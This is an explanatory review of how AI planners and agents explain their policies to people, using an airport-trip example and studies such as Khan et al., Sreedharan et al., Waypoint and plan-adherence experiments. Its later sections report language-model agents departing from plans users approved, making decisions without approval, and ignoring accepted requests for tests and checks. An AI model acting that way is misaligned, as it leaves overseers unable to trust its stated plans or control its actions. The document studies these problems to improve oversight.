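Percentages are precise, but readers may not know what they are percentages of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what this forecast means. The correct reading is that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. New York was the only city where most people chose it. In the four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day. A traveller who reads "25% chance of delay" could similarly think that the trip will take 25% longer.

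"3 trips in 12" avoids this confusion because it names the things it counts. Frequencies also make it easier to combine chances, as long as they all refer to the same group of trips:

| Out of 12 trips | Up to 150 minutes | More than 150 minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Regular train | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Suppose the traveller's employer wants to know how many of the long trips involve a regular train. The table shows directly that two out of three do. With percentages, the employer would have to multiply the 33% chance of a regular train by the 50% chance of a long trip on one, then divide by the overall 25% chance of a long trip.

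Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies, and have mostly tested them on problems with the same structure, such as working out the chance of a disease after a positive test. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined the results of 35 articles. On average, about 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities, and about 24% when given natural frequencies. Since about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies, the assistant should calculate the figure the traveller needs if it knows which one that is.

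None of these experiments involved an agent's policy, but the rain forecast is fairly similar to one because it also gives a single probability to people who have to plan their day.

### Two descriptions of the airport trip

A description that follows only the most likely path might read:

> Walk to the city station and take the express downtown. Take the shuttle to the terminal, check in and wait 15 minutes for the gate announcement. You will be on the plane 1 hour and 55 minutes after leaving home.

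The time is usually wrong, and the instructions are incomplete. If a regular train arrives, the traveller might let it go and wait for an express. If there is no announcement after 15 minutes, the traveller has no instruction.

A fuller version adds the main contingency and the chance of a long trip:

> Walk to the city station and take the first train downtown, whether it is an express or a regular train. Keep your cash voucher for the shuttle to the terminal. Check in, wait until they announce the gate, and then board. Out of 12 trips like this, 9 take two and a half hours or less, and 3 take longer. The type of train makes the biggest difference to the travel time. On 4 of the 12 trips, the first train is a regular one, which takes 35 minutes longer than the express, and 2 of those 4 trips take more than two and a half hours.

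This version is more than twice as long, but its first paragraph covers every state the policy can reach. The voucher reminder adds the fact that the shortest shuttle rule leaves out. The description gives no separate odds for the gate announcement because the traveller can't act on them and the figures for the whole trip already include them.

People would very likely judge the trip better from the second description, but the studies of robot teams and of language-model summaries didn't compare texts that differed only in whether they gave the odds. For a traveller with only two hours, the important number is instead the 8 trips in 12 that take longer, so the assistant should ask about the deadline before writing the description.

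## Answering why-questions with a simplified model

Even the fuller description of the airport trip doesn't explain why the assistant ignores the taxi. Unlike a summary, a justification may need facts about trips the policy never makes, such as what happens to someone who arrives downtown without a voucher.

The full justification for a policy is the calculation that produced it, but for a large problem that calculation is far too long to read. Some researchers shorten it by reporting only the few results that answer the question. Others simplify the description of the task until a person can check the answer.

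### The fewest statements that prove an action best

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, built a program that explains why an agent recommends an action. They start from the value of a policy, which is the average total reward it collects:

V = Σ f(s) × r(s).

Here f(s) is the average number of times the policy visits state s, and r(s) is the reward for being there. The program puts the most important of these terms into sentence templates. A typical sentence gives roughly how many times an action is likely to lead to a certain state, and how that compares with the other actions.

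A sentence like this can be true without justifying the action, because even a poor action may be the best way to reach one particular state. Khan and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of sentences that proves the chosen action best. The program adds terms in order of importance until their total exceeds the value of the best alternative. It counts each omitted term at the lowest possible reward, so the omitted terms could not overturn the result.

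Suppose the traveller scores 90 points for boarding the plane and 15 for riding an express, where there is room to work. The policy always reaches the plane and gets an express two days in three, so it is worth 90 + 2/3 × 15 = 100 points. At home, the only alternative is the taxi, which never leads to the plane and is worth nothing, so the sentence about reaching the plane is enough to justify walking to the station. But if a bus also runs from the city station to downtown, taking it is worth 90 points, the same as the policy scores for boarding the plane, so the program needs a second sentence about the express.

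Close decisions also needed more sentences in the researchers' tests. When recommending university courses, the program explained its choices in 182 situations, needing one sentence in 134 and two in 48. On average, the best alternative was worth 46% as much as the recommended courses when one sentence was enough, and 81% as much when the program needed two. The explanations stay short because their length depends on the number of different rewards, and this task had only four possible terms. In a second task, prompting people with dementia while they wash their hands, the program never needed more than six of 19 terms.

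These sentences give neither the rewards nor the value of the best alternative, so they amount to a proof only for someone who already knows both. One explanation recommends two courses because they lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The program uses this wording whenever the figure is less than twice the next highest, so the best alternative might have anywhere from a 44% to an 86% chance of the same result.

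The frequencies can also be hard to interpret. In the handwashing task, one explanation puts the number of times the agent will not need to issue a prompt at 12.71. The task has 100 steps, but each step counts 5% less than the one before, so the figure can't exceed about 20. A nurse who counted the steps without a prompt would get a different number. Khan and colleagues accept that users may need to hear about this weighting.

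They tried the course explanations on 37 computer science students. Each student saw three recommendations with explanations from the program and two with explanations from human advisers. For the program's explanations, the students gave these answers:

- They said they understood the explanation without further information in 59% of cases.
- They believed it was accurate in 76%.
- They said it gave them extra information that helped them decide in 71%.
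- They wanted more information in 69%, often about things the system ignored, such as their interests and career plans.

Students at first disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine of them. When asked which explanations were most convincing, 57% chose both kinds together, 32% the adviser's alone and 11% the program's alone.

The study measured what students thought of the explanations but did not test what they understood. A student could find the courses convincing without being able to estimate the chance of finishing the degree on time. Some students who wanted more information asked for the frequencies for other actions, which suggests they had noticed the gap in the proof. The researchers later extended the program to compare the recommended action with one the student prefers, in the same terms.

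Even with that comparison, a student learns that the chance of finishing is 86% but not which courses put finishing at risk. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* instead answers why-questions with causal models, which can produce several kinds of explanation for the same action.

### Turning a question into a threshold

Sreedharan and colleagues want readers to be able to check the answer themselves. *Explain It As Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*, the source of the airport example, describes a hypothetical robot chef that reports it can't bake a cake. The chef's planner works out every movement and allows for slips, in more detail than its owner could follow. But the chef has no whisk, so it couldn't bake the cake even if its movements were perfect. The owner only needs to know that mixing requires a whisk, and a short imagined attempt can show the chef failing at that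 step.

To find such an answer, the program first turns the question into a threshold. "Why this policy and not that one?" asks why the alternative isn't better. In this framework, the better policy is the one with the higher chance of reaching the goal or, if the chances are equal, the lower average cost. The answer therefore takes one of three forms:

- No alternative has an average cost below a certain amount.
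- No alternative can reach the goal at all.
- No alternative has more than a certain chance of reaching the goal.

For the airport trip, the answer to "Why not take the taxi?" is that no policy starting with the taxi can reach the plane. The answer to "Why can't I be on the plane in an hour?" is that no policy takes less than 60 minutes on average.

Sreedharan and colleagues also use the threshold to define the inferential gap precisely. They consider how long the agent and the person would each take to establish, from a given description of the task, whether the threshold holds. The time is infinite for someone who can't do it. There is a gap if the two times differ, and a good explanation replaces the description with one that lets the person check the threshold faster. Nobody has a formula for how long a person would take, so the researchers use stand-ins, such as the time a planning program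 needs or the length of the description.

The reader may still need help with the simplified description, so the program adds a "witness", such as a sample run that demonstrates the point. For the taxi question, the description only has to cover the voucher, and the witness is a trip that ends downtown without a voucher.

### Four ways to make the task easier

The framework's four kinds of simplification change the description of the task, whereas the methods that merge states or build decision trees simplify the policy.

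To drop a fact from the model, the program deletes it from every condition and effect. If two results of an action become identical, the program adds their probabilities and keeps the lower cost. For example, the chef's mixing produces plain batter with probability 1/2, bubbly batter with probability 1/4, and no batter with probability 1/4. Without the fact about bubbles, the first two results are identical, so mixing produces batter with probability 3/4.

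Removing chance from the model turns each possible result of an action into a separate action that always has that result. The traveller can then choose both to catch an express and to hear the gate announcement after one wait.

**Splitting off a subgoal.** The program replaces the goal with one of the task's landmarks. For example, if reaching the terminal takes more than an hour, so does reaching the plane.

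The program simplifies the model by removing actions and facts that can never be reached from the starting state. For example, an AI chef in a private kitchen doesn't have to mention that it can use an industrial mixer.

A simplification is sound if every threshold that holds in the simplified task also holds in the full one. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that all four kinds are sound. None can raise the lowest possible cost or reduce the best possible chance of success, so the simplified task is never harder than the full one. For example, if the simplified task must take more than an hour, the full task must too.

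The reverse inference isn't sound, because a threshold that holds in the full task may fail in the simplified one. The table shows this for three questions about the airport trip.

| Description of the task | Lowest average time | Why not in 60 minutes? | Why not in 90 minutes? | Why not in 120 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | 141⅔ minutes | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Chance removed | 115 minutes | Answered | Answered | Not answered |
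| Chance removed, only as far as the terminal | 80 minutes | Answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| Chance removed, voucher dropped | 65 minutes | Answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| Chance removed, voucher dropped, only as far as the terminal | 30 minutes | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |

A very simple answer is enough for the traveller who asks about an hour, but the one who asks about two hours needs to know about the slow trains and late announcements, because the trip would take less than two hours without them. The right amount of detail therefore depends on the question as well as the task.

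The table also shows that a sound description can still mislead people. When the description leaves out the voucher, the quickest trip is a taxi followed by the shuttle, which takes 65 minutes. This correctly shows that no trip takes less than an hour, but a traveller who trusted the description would take the taxi and get stuck downtown. The traveller therefore needs to know that the description is simplified as much as they need the answer. Sreedharan and colleagues require the program to label every simplified description as a simplification and, if possible, to state how it differs from the full one.

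A simplified task also can't show that the agent's own policy is as good as the agent claims. Because the simplified task is easier than the real one, it can prove that no trip takes less than 115 minutes, but not that the average is at most 141⅔ minutes, which the traveller also wants to know.

Close alternatives are another difficulty, as they were for Khan and colleagues. With the 65-minute bus from the city station, the rest of the trip averages 130 minutes instead of 126⅔. If the description left out chance, the bus trip would take only 115 minutes, so it must keep the uncertain gate announcement to show that the bus is worse. A person would probably leave out everything after downtown, which is the same for both, and compare the 65-minute bus ride with the train ride's average of 61⅔ minutes. The framework doesn't use this shortcut because it compares the total for the bus with a fixed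 threshold.

To find a simple description, the program starts with the facts in the goal and adds others until the description meets the threshold. It then tries removing chance, splitting off a subgoal and cutting irrelevant parts, and keeps each change if the description still meets the threshold. On problems from planning competitions, the reduction in size varied widely. The average size of the lift-control problems fell from 75 to 8, while a set of problems with no solution shrank only from 145 to 116.

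Some searches took much longer than a person would wait. For a set of air-travel problems, the program needed more than three hours on average to find a description, which a planner could then solve in about a second. A shorter description also isn't always easier for a computer. For a set of driving problems, the descriptions shrank to an eighth of their original size but took a planner twice as long to solve, although both times were well under a second. The only questions about the number of steps in these tests were why the agent couldn't finish in fewer than five, and a stricter threshold would probably require more detail.

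### When the answer depends on chance

A model that leaves out chance can explain why something is impossible, but not why success is only 70% likely. If every action has only one possible result, each plan either reaches the goal or doesn't, so the best possible chance of success is either 0% or 100%.

For the airport trip, suppose the plane leaves 100 minutes after the traveller sets out. Even in the best case, with an express and an announcement after one wait, the trip takes 115 minutes. The assistant can therefore ignore the probabilities and show that the traveller can't catch the plane.

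If the plane leaves after 150 minutes instead, the traveller catches it three days in four. With chance removed, they catch it every time, so the simplified task can't explain the failures. Removing chance is still sound, because it never supports a false answer, even though it can't support the true one in this case. Splitting off "downtown" as a subgoal doesn't help, since the traveller always reaches downtown.

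A real answer has to include both the slow trains and the late announcements. The assistant can still drop unrelated facts, such as those about luggage, but the reader must combine the remaining probabilities or trust the assistant's arithmetic.

Removing only some of the randomness would sometimes be enough. If an express always came but the gate announcement stayed uncertain, the traveller would catch the plane seven times in eight, or 87.5% of the time. This would explain why success isn't 90% likely, with only one chance event to think about. In this step, the framework instead removes all the randomness at once.

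### Testing the simplifications on readers

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the four simplifications with 180 people recruited online. Participants read a dialogue in which a system estimated how long it would take to catch a flight and a traveller asked why the trip couldn't take just an hour. The system answered with a description of the task and one sample trip. Participants then had to work out how the traveller could speed up the trip. They had 15 minutes for the whole quiz, and the two fastest people in each group to get everything right earned a bonus.

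Each of the six groups had 30 people. One group read a description with all four simplifications, four groups each read a description missing one simplification, and the last group read the full model. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a simple reading check or ran out of time. The average times below include only people who answered correctly.

| Description | Characters | People counted | Correct answers | Average time | Satisfied |
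|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 27 | 22 (81%) | 238 seconds | 85% |
| Chance kept | 1,805 | 27 | 23 (85%) | 281 seconds | 81% |
| Irrelevant parts kept | 2,274 | 27 | 24 (89%) | 370 seconds | 81% |
| No subgoal | 2,429 | 24 | 17 (71%) | 249 seconds | 67% |
| All facts kept | 3,211 | 24 | 20 (83%) | 300 seconds | 67% |
| Full model | 4,596 | 21 | 18 (86%) | 394 seconds | 90% |

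The clearest result is that readers of the full model took 66% longer than readers of the simplest description (p = 0.0004). Part of the difference must be reading time, because the full model's text was three times as long.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a drastic reduction in correct answers, from 22 with the simplest description to 18 with the full model. But they had excluded nine people from the full-model group and only three from the simplest-description group. Among those they counted, readers of the full model were right slightly more often. If the excluded people count as wrong, 60% of the full-model group and 73% of the simplest-description group answered correctly. That is a difference of four people in groups of 30, which could easily be due to chance. The long text may have caused some of the exclusions, but the published results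 don't separate people who ran out of time from those who failed the reading check.

The scoring was also lenient. Two of the five options were correct, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it included at least one of them. A person who picked one option at random would be marked correct 40% of the time, and a person who picked two at random would be marked correct 70% of the time.

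Readers were most satisfied with the full model, and the researchers suggest that its length may have impressed them. But the difference was small, with 19 of 21 readers satisfied, compared with 23 of 27 for the simplest description. One more dissatisfied reader would have lowered the full model's figure to 86%, so the study doesn't establish that people prefer it. The study does show that people can be satisfied with an explanation that takes them much longer to use, so satisfaction ratings would have been a poor way to choose between these texts.

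In the other groups, keeping all the facts slowed readers significantly (p = 0.029), as did keeping the irrelevant parts (p = 0.002). Keeping chance did not slow them significantly (p = 0.096), and neither did leaving out the subgoal (p = 0.34). The researchers compared five groups with the simplest description and report no correction for multiple comparisons. Under a common strict correction, which would require p to be below 0.01, the result for keeping all the facts would no longer be significant.

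Length alone doesn't explain the times. Readers who had all the facts got a text about 900 characters longer than those who had the irrelevant parts, yet they finished 70 seconds sooner. The results for the group without a subgoal are harder to interpret. This group read the same task description as the group with the irrelevant parts, followed by a sample trip that continued to the plane instead of stopping at the terminal. Its successful readers were two minutes faster, but fewer people succeeded. Sreedharan and colleagues think that the longer trip led people to wrong conclusions. People in this group may also have hurried more, or the groups may have differed to begin with.

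These results don't show that chance made the full model hard. Readers who had the probabilities took 44 seconds longer on average, but the published margins of error are compatible with anything from 10 seconds less to about 100 seconds more. They answered correctly about as often as those without them. In this group, 88% said they understood probabilities.

The results also don't show that chance is harmless, because the participants could ignore it. The traveller asked why the trip couldn't take an hour, and even a lucky trip takes longer than that. A fairer test would ask why the traveller has only a 75% chance of catching the plane, which nobody can answer without the probabilities. Khan's *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* lists competing objectives and the long-range effects of actions, alongside chance, as reasons why policies are hard to explain.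 The six-condition study is consistent with chance being only one of several obstacles, but it had just 17 to 24 successful readers per group, too few to rank them.

### Questioning a planner in conversation

One answer often leads to another question. A traveller who learns that the taxi uses up the voucher may ask whether they could buy a second one. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues built a system that lets people question a planner in their own words (*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, 2026).

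The planner handles tasks that don't leave time for every goal, and it explains its plans using conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a smallest set of goals that can't all be achieved together, and a correction is a smallest set the user could give up to make the rest possible. In the researchers' example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match conflict because both happen in the evening, so giving up either one is a correction. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system answers that they would have to give up the match.

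A language model translates between the user and the planner. It identifies the question's type and the goals the question refers to, and the planner calculates the conflicts and corrections. The language model then puts the result into everyday language. It doesn't have to calculate the answer itself, although it could still misstate the planner's result. The language model also suggests questions, because people in a pilot study had trouble thinking of any.

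In the main study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon with 19 goals, each worth a certain number of points. The goals had 224 conflicts. Sixty-six people used the language-model interface, and 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers from templates. Everyone had 15 minutes to find a plan with as many points as possible.

People with the language model scored an average of 20.8 out of 27 points, and the others scored 20.5, which was not a significant difference. Ten and nine people, respectively, found the best plan. Here too, people's opinion of the explanations differed from the measured effect on performance, as those with the language model rated their explanations as significantly more helpful, both for improving the plan and for making the task less difficult.

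Users who conversed with the language model asked 11.4 questions on average, half as many as the others. The system suggested 61.7% of these questions. The questions led to an average of 41.7 queries to the planner, because a single question, such as whether any other goal would fit, could trigger a separate query for each remaining goal. Half the conversations ended after one question and one answer.

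In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that conversational explanations build on one another. But people who were more motivated or better at planning may have both asked more questions and scored higher, so the correlation doesn't show that asking helped.

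The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model, GPT-4.1-mini, had interpreted 91 correctly. That model is much weaker than current ones, so the error rate is probably out of date. A more important limitation is that the researchers did not measure whether the model's final explanations matched the planner's results, since a user cannot easily tell when a fluent answer is wrong.

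Every action in the task had only one possible result, so any set of goals was either possible or impossible, and the planner could answer "Can I also do this?" with yes or no. In a stochastic environment, the answer often depends on how much risk the person will accept. Steinmetz and colleagues cover this kind of problem in their work on how the properties of policies depend on one another, but the conversational study didn't test it.

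Suppose the airport traveller wants to be on the plane within 130 minutes and asks whether there is time for a 15-minute breakfast on the way to the city station. Breakfast would reduce the chance of arriving in time from 1/2 to 1/3, but a planner that removed chance from its model would simply answer yes, because the quickest trip takes 115 minutes. The traveller needs both probabilities to decide whether to stop.

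## Plans that language-model agents show for approval

Most language-model agents have no explicit model of the task. If a traveller asks one about breakfast, the answer will be fluent, but usually no program has calculated it. At each step, the language model reads the request, its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes the next action as text. Other software carries out the action, such as searching a website or editing a file, and adds the result to the record.

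A language-model agent still follows a policy. Its state includes all the text in the model's context, and its environment is stochastic because the agent can't predict exactly what a search will return. The policy is usually randomised too, since the model samples its words from a range of likely ones. Nobody could write the policy out as a table, because it would need a row for every possible context.

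The user sees a list of steps that the model writes before it starts. The list is a short summary of a policy that nobody has written down, though it looks like a deterministic plan. *TLdR*'s program finds landmarks by examining the policy, but a language model only forecasts what it will do, and the forecast may be wrong. But the agent reads its list while it works, so editing the list can change what the agent does, whereas editing a list of landmarks would not.

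### Drafting, review, execution and re-planning

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a "plan mode" for this purpose, which Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, describe. With the re-planning that often follows, the process has four stages:

1. The agent reads the relevant files, runs commands to see how the parts fit together, and drafts a plan of what it will change.
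2. The developer reviews the plan, asks for revisions (or, in some tools, edits it directly) and accepts it.
3. The agent carries out the plan one action at a time.
4. If a result doesn't fit the plan, the agent may change course, and it doesn't necessarily ask for approval again.

Some tools, including GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro, split the plan into a specification, a technical plan and a task list, and the developer reviews each before the agent writes the next.

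Suppose the airport assistant works this way and shows the plan "walk to the city station, take the express downtown, take the shuttle, check in, board". The trip can differ from this plan for several reasons. The shuttle company might cancel the service unexpectedly. The plan also leaves out its assumption that the traveller still has the voucher. And it has no instruction for a regular train, although one comes every third day. In each case the model decides on the spot what to do, without the traveller's approval.

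Developers describe similar problems. One of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed had seen a plan that relied on an impossible network connection. The restriction that ruled it out appeared only in another team's documentation, which the agent hadn't read. In Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a developer gives the example of a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write code for exactly that route, even though the developer wanted to be able to adjust the length of the break.

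An interface can also reveal such decisions after the agent has started. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a side panel that lists choices the agent makes without asking. In a study with 16 people, the panel helped participants notice things they had never specified but increased their mental workload.

### How closely agents follow their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans and then work through four sets of tasks. The agent could see its plan throughout but was free to depart from it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the stated order, allowing for extra actions in between.

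| Tasks | Average steps in the plan | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 6.1–7.6 | 22–27% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 4.8–5.7 | 28–45% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.6–5.6 | 12–25% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 5.1–6.7 | 42–68% |

Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. Across the three models, agents in the household tasks kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable, because one skipped step is enough to fail the check. If an agent had an 85% chance of following each step, it would keep to 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans. The actual decline was steeper, perhaps because tasks with longer plans were also harder.

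These figures are rough. On 100 of the household runs, agreement between the program and each of two human judges was only modest (0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35), so even people apparently find it difficult to tell whether an agent followed its plan.

An agent can also depart from its plan and still complete the task. DeepSeek-V4 kept to its plan in 27% of household runs but completed the task in 48%, so at least a fifth of its runs succeeded without following the plan. Another language model's ratings of the plans also predicted success poorly, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.18.

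Oota and colleagues also tested software that makes the agent follow its plan. DeepSeek-V4 then completed 56% of the household tasks with a fixed plan, 63% when it revised the plan after each step, and 84% when it divided the task into subgoals. It completed 92% when it carried out several plans and picked the best result, but that method gave it extra attempts. Revising after each step worked better than a fixed plan for all three models in the household tasks, but the fixed plan worked better for two of them in the software repairs. Enforcing a plan makes the list of steps a more accurate description of what the agent does and can also improve results, but the best way to enforce it depends on the task and the model.

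Developers can also write the plan themselves. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix software bugs with one of four models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The agent fixed more bugs with this plan than with no plan, and reminding it of the plan every five steps raised the success rate further. Adding sensible-looking phases at the start of the plan sometimes lowered the success rate. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so approving a bad plan can be worse than skipping the planning stage.

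The researchers score how well the agent follows the plan by multiplying three numbers and taking the cube root. The numbers are the share of planned phases that occur, the share that occur in the right order, and a measure that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.63 overall. An agent can therefore get a fairly high score without testing its patch, the omission a reviewer would care about most. On a harder set of bugs, the scores fell by an average of 13%. All four models are now old, so these results may not apply to current agents.

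### Running the same plan twice

Even an agent that follows its plan may behave differently the next time. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) measured this in *The Default Trap* on 160 tasks, mostly in customer service. In each task, the agent could usefully look up two pieces of information in either order, and the plan determined which came first. When the researchers repeated a run with the same plan and inputs, the agent's first lookup differed in 0–18% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task.

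If two runs each involve ten independent decisions, with a 5% chance of differing at each one, they will match on all ten about 60% of the time. With an 18% chance, they will match on all ten about 14% of the time. Some differences won't matter to the user.

The plan strongly affected this decision. In the retail tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the first item 91% of the time when the plan gave it priority and 0.3% of the time when the plan gave the other item priority. Without a plan, it chose the first item 85% of the time. Li and colleagues traced this kind of default to the order of a customer's records on the list, which few users would think of. In a follow-up with three models, reversing that order changed the agent's default choice by 63–98 percentage points, but the order made almost no difference when a priority was stated.

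One sentence in a plan can therefore settle a question that would otherwise depend on how a list is laid out. But following that sentence didn't reliably help the agent finish the task. Over 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan ranged from 19 percentage points below to 8 above the rate without one, and none of the differences in the retail and airline tasks was clearly distinguishable from zero.

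These agents followed a single priority much more closely than Oota and colleagues' agents followed whole plans. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. A plan may lose influence as a run gets longer, which would also explain why frequent reminders helped the coding agents.

### People who trusted good and bad plans equally

Asking people to approve a plan protects them only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The six tasks included repaying a credit card and booking a flight. The assistant's initial plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. About half the participants could edit the plans. Independently of this, about half could check and correct each action as the assistant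 carried it out.

The researchers report how often people's trust matched the quality of the plan. These figures imply that, among participants who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans to produce the right outcome, the same share as trusted the correct plans. One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it never completed both trades when the plan wasn't edited. About 85% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan still trusted it to do so.

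A correct plan could fail too. The plan for a trip to Japan covered every requirement, and 81% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. But the assistant had to choose from several itineraries, and it usually picked one that didn't match the request. It got the trip right only 6% of the time when people couldn't edit the plan or check the assistant's actions, and 23% of the time when they could check the actions. The plan included the choice but gave no rule for making it, so even a careful reader couldn't have seen the problem.

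Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes more reasonable than it looks. The credit-card plan was flawed, but the assistant still got the right result 78% of the time without help.

Editing the plans raised the success rate for the currency trades from 0% to 10–13%, but made all three correct plans worse on average. The success rate for setting an alarm fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who could edit the plans also reported more mental demand and frustration. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the success rates are out of date. There is less reason to think readers have got better at spotting a flaw in a well-written plan, and they may get less practice if flaws are rare.

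### What developers gain from plans

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers used planning to agree on a design before any code existed, because changing a plan takes less work than changing finished code. They also used it to divide work into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it made a technical decision in one part and a different one hours later.

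Planning also reduces the need to supervise the agent while it works. The developers rarely watched a run, and two said correcting an agent halfway through was inefficient and unreliable. One of them preferred to stop the agent, change the instructions and start again. Catching a misunderstanding before the run avoids both the correction and the restart.

The same developers relied heavily on plans when they reviewed the finished work. Several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." Checking only the plan is risky because agents often depart from it. Many developers also ran tests or read the code, which can catch departures that matter.

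In Felder and colleagues' interviews, six of the ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited their reading time or gave the review little attention. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. This was sometimes sensible, because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another skipped a section, though reading it would have saved half an hour later.

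### Reviewing plans with Waypoint

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make this review more effective. In a Waypoint plan, the agent states what it will leave alone and which sources it couldn't inspect, and shows the evidence for each important assumption. If the code doesn't support an assumption, the agent must include a later check or explain what happens if the assumption is false. The agent also lists important decisions with the alternatives it rejected, and ends each phase with criteria for a test or a person to confirm. Developers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a criterion, and the agent then revises the plan.

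Sixteen people each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on. They used Waypoint for one and the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. The agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision.

| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests, criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
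| Requests to correct or add required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Participants' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for the agent to do the work | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of the agent's work | $3.29 | $4.15 |

With Waypoint, people asked for more substantive changes, and the agents were more likely to make them. The agents may have complied more often partly because Waypoint's instructions also require them to record evidence, during execution, that they have met each criterion. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored under the built-in modes concerned tests, final checks or working in small increments. The numbers are small, and the requests differed between the two conditions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

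People were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan by itself (3.9 against 3.4 on a five-point scale), and 15 of 16 thought Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. Their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly, but the quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing code, so it could easily have missed an improvement in their understanding of the plan.

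All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, and so did 16 that the agents produced without a plan. One of the 32 passed even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions. The accepted plan made this omission visible, so having a plan is useful even when it doesn't affect the test results.

### Editing a plan as a graph

When several agents share a task, a list of steps doesn't show which agent needs another's results. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, which draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one agent, and the arrows show where its results go. Users can edit the graph by hand, or ask a language model to rewrite the whole plan or a selected part, merge several boxes, or split one.

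Thirteen people from an industry research lab used AMBIPOM and a basic version without the last three options to repair faulty plans. Their plans were slightly better with the basic version, although automatic merging and splitting reduced their mental effort. Ten of the 13 usually inspected the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. As the sessions went on, people grew tired and began to accept plausible results without checking them, so careful review of early plans may not predict careful review of later ones.

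The researchers also tested the language model's repairs on 1,150 plans that they had broken on purpose. For arithmetic problems, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% of the time when it rewrote a selected part. The difference was largest when the repair required merging parallel subtasks (76% versus 2%) or adding a missing step (86% versus 13%). In partial rewrites, the model received only the selected part and had to keep that part's connections to the rest of the plan unchanged.

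A partial rewrite does not change the steps a reviewer has approved. A complete rewrite usually preserved them too, with 97–100% of the other steps unchanged on average, but the reviewer has to compare the two versions to be sure. Highlighting every change, as Waypoint does for direct edits, makes this comparison much easier.

### Contingencies, milestones and odds

These interfaces use some of the devices that researchers developed for explaining policies.

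| Interface | Contingencies | Milestones | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute assistant | None in the plan; some users can correct each action | The main steps | None |
| Waypoint | Consequences of some assumptions being false | Criteria at the end of each phase | None |
| AMBIPOM | None in the graph; users can revise the plan after a failure | Subtasks and their results | None |

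Milestones are the most common form of plan that these agents show for approval. Waypoint's criteria have an advantage over *TLdR*'s landmarks because a reader can choose them and later check whether the agent met them. But no program has verified that every successful run must meet these criteria, and the agent can still meet them in ways that nobody approved.

Contingencies are rarer, and most are instructions to ask a person or make a new plan. This is reasonable for unforeseeable events. For predictable ones, a short rule such as "take the first train, whichever it is" would spare the traveller a decision on the platform. A rule can also set a limit that covers many events, such as "ask me before spending the voucher". The agent might not follow the rule, so the software around it would need to enforce any important limit.

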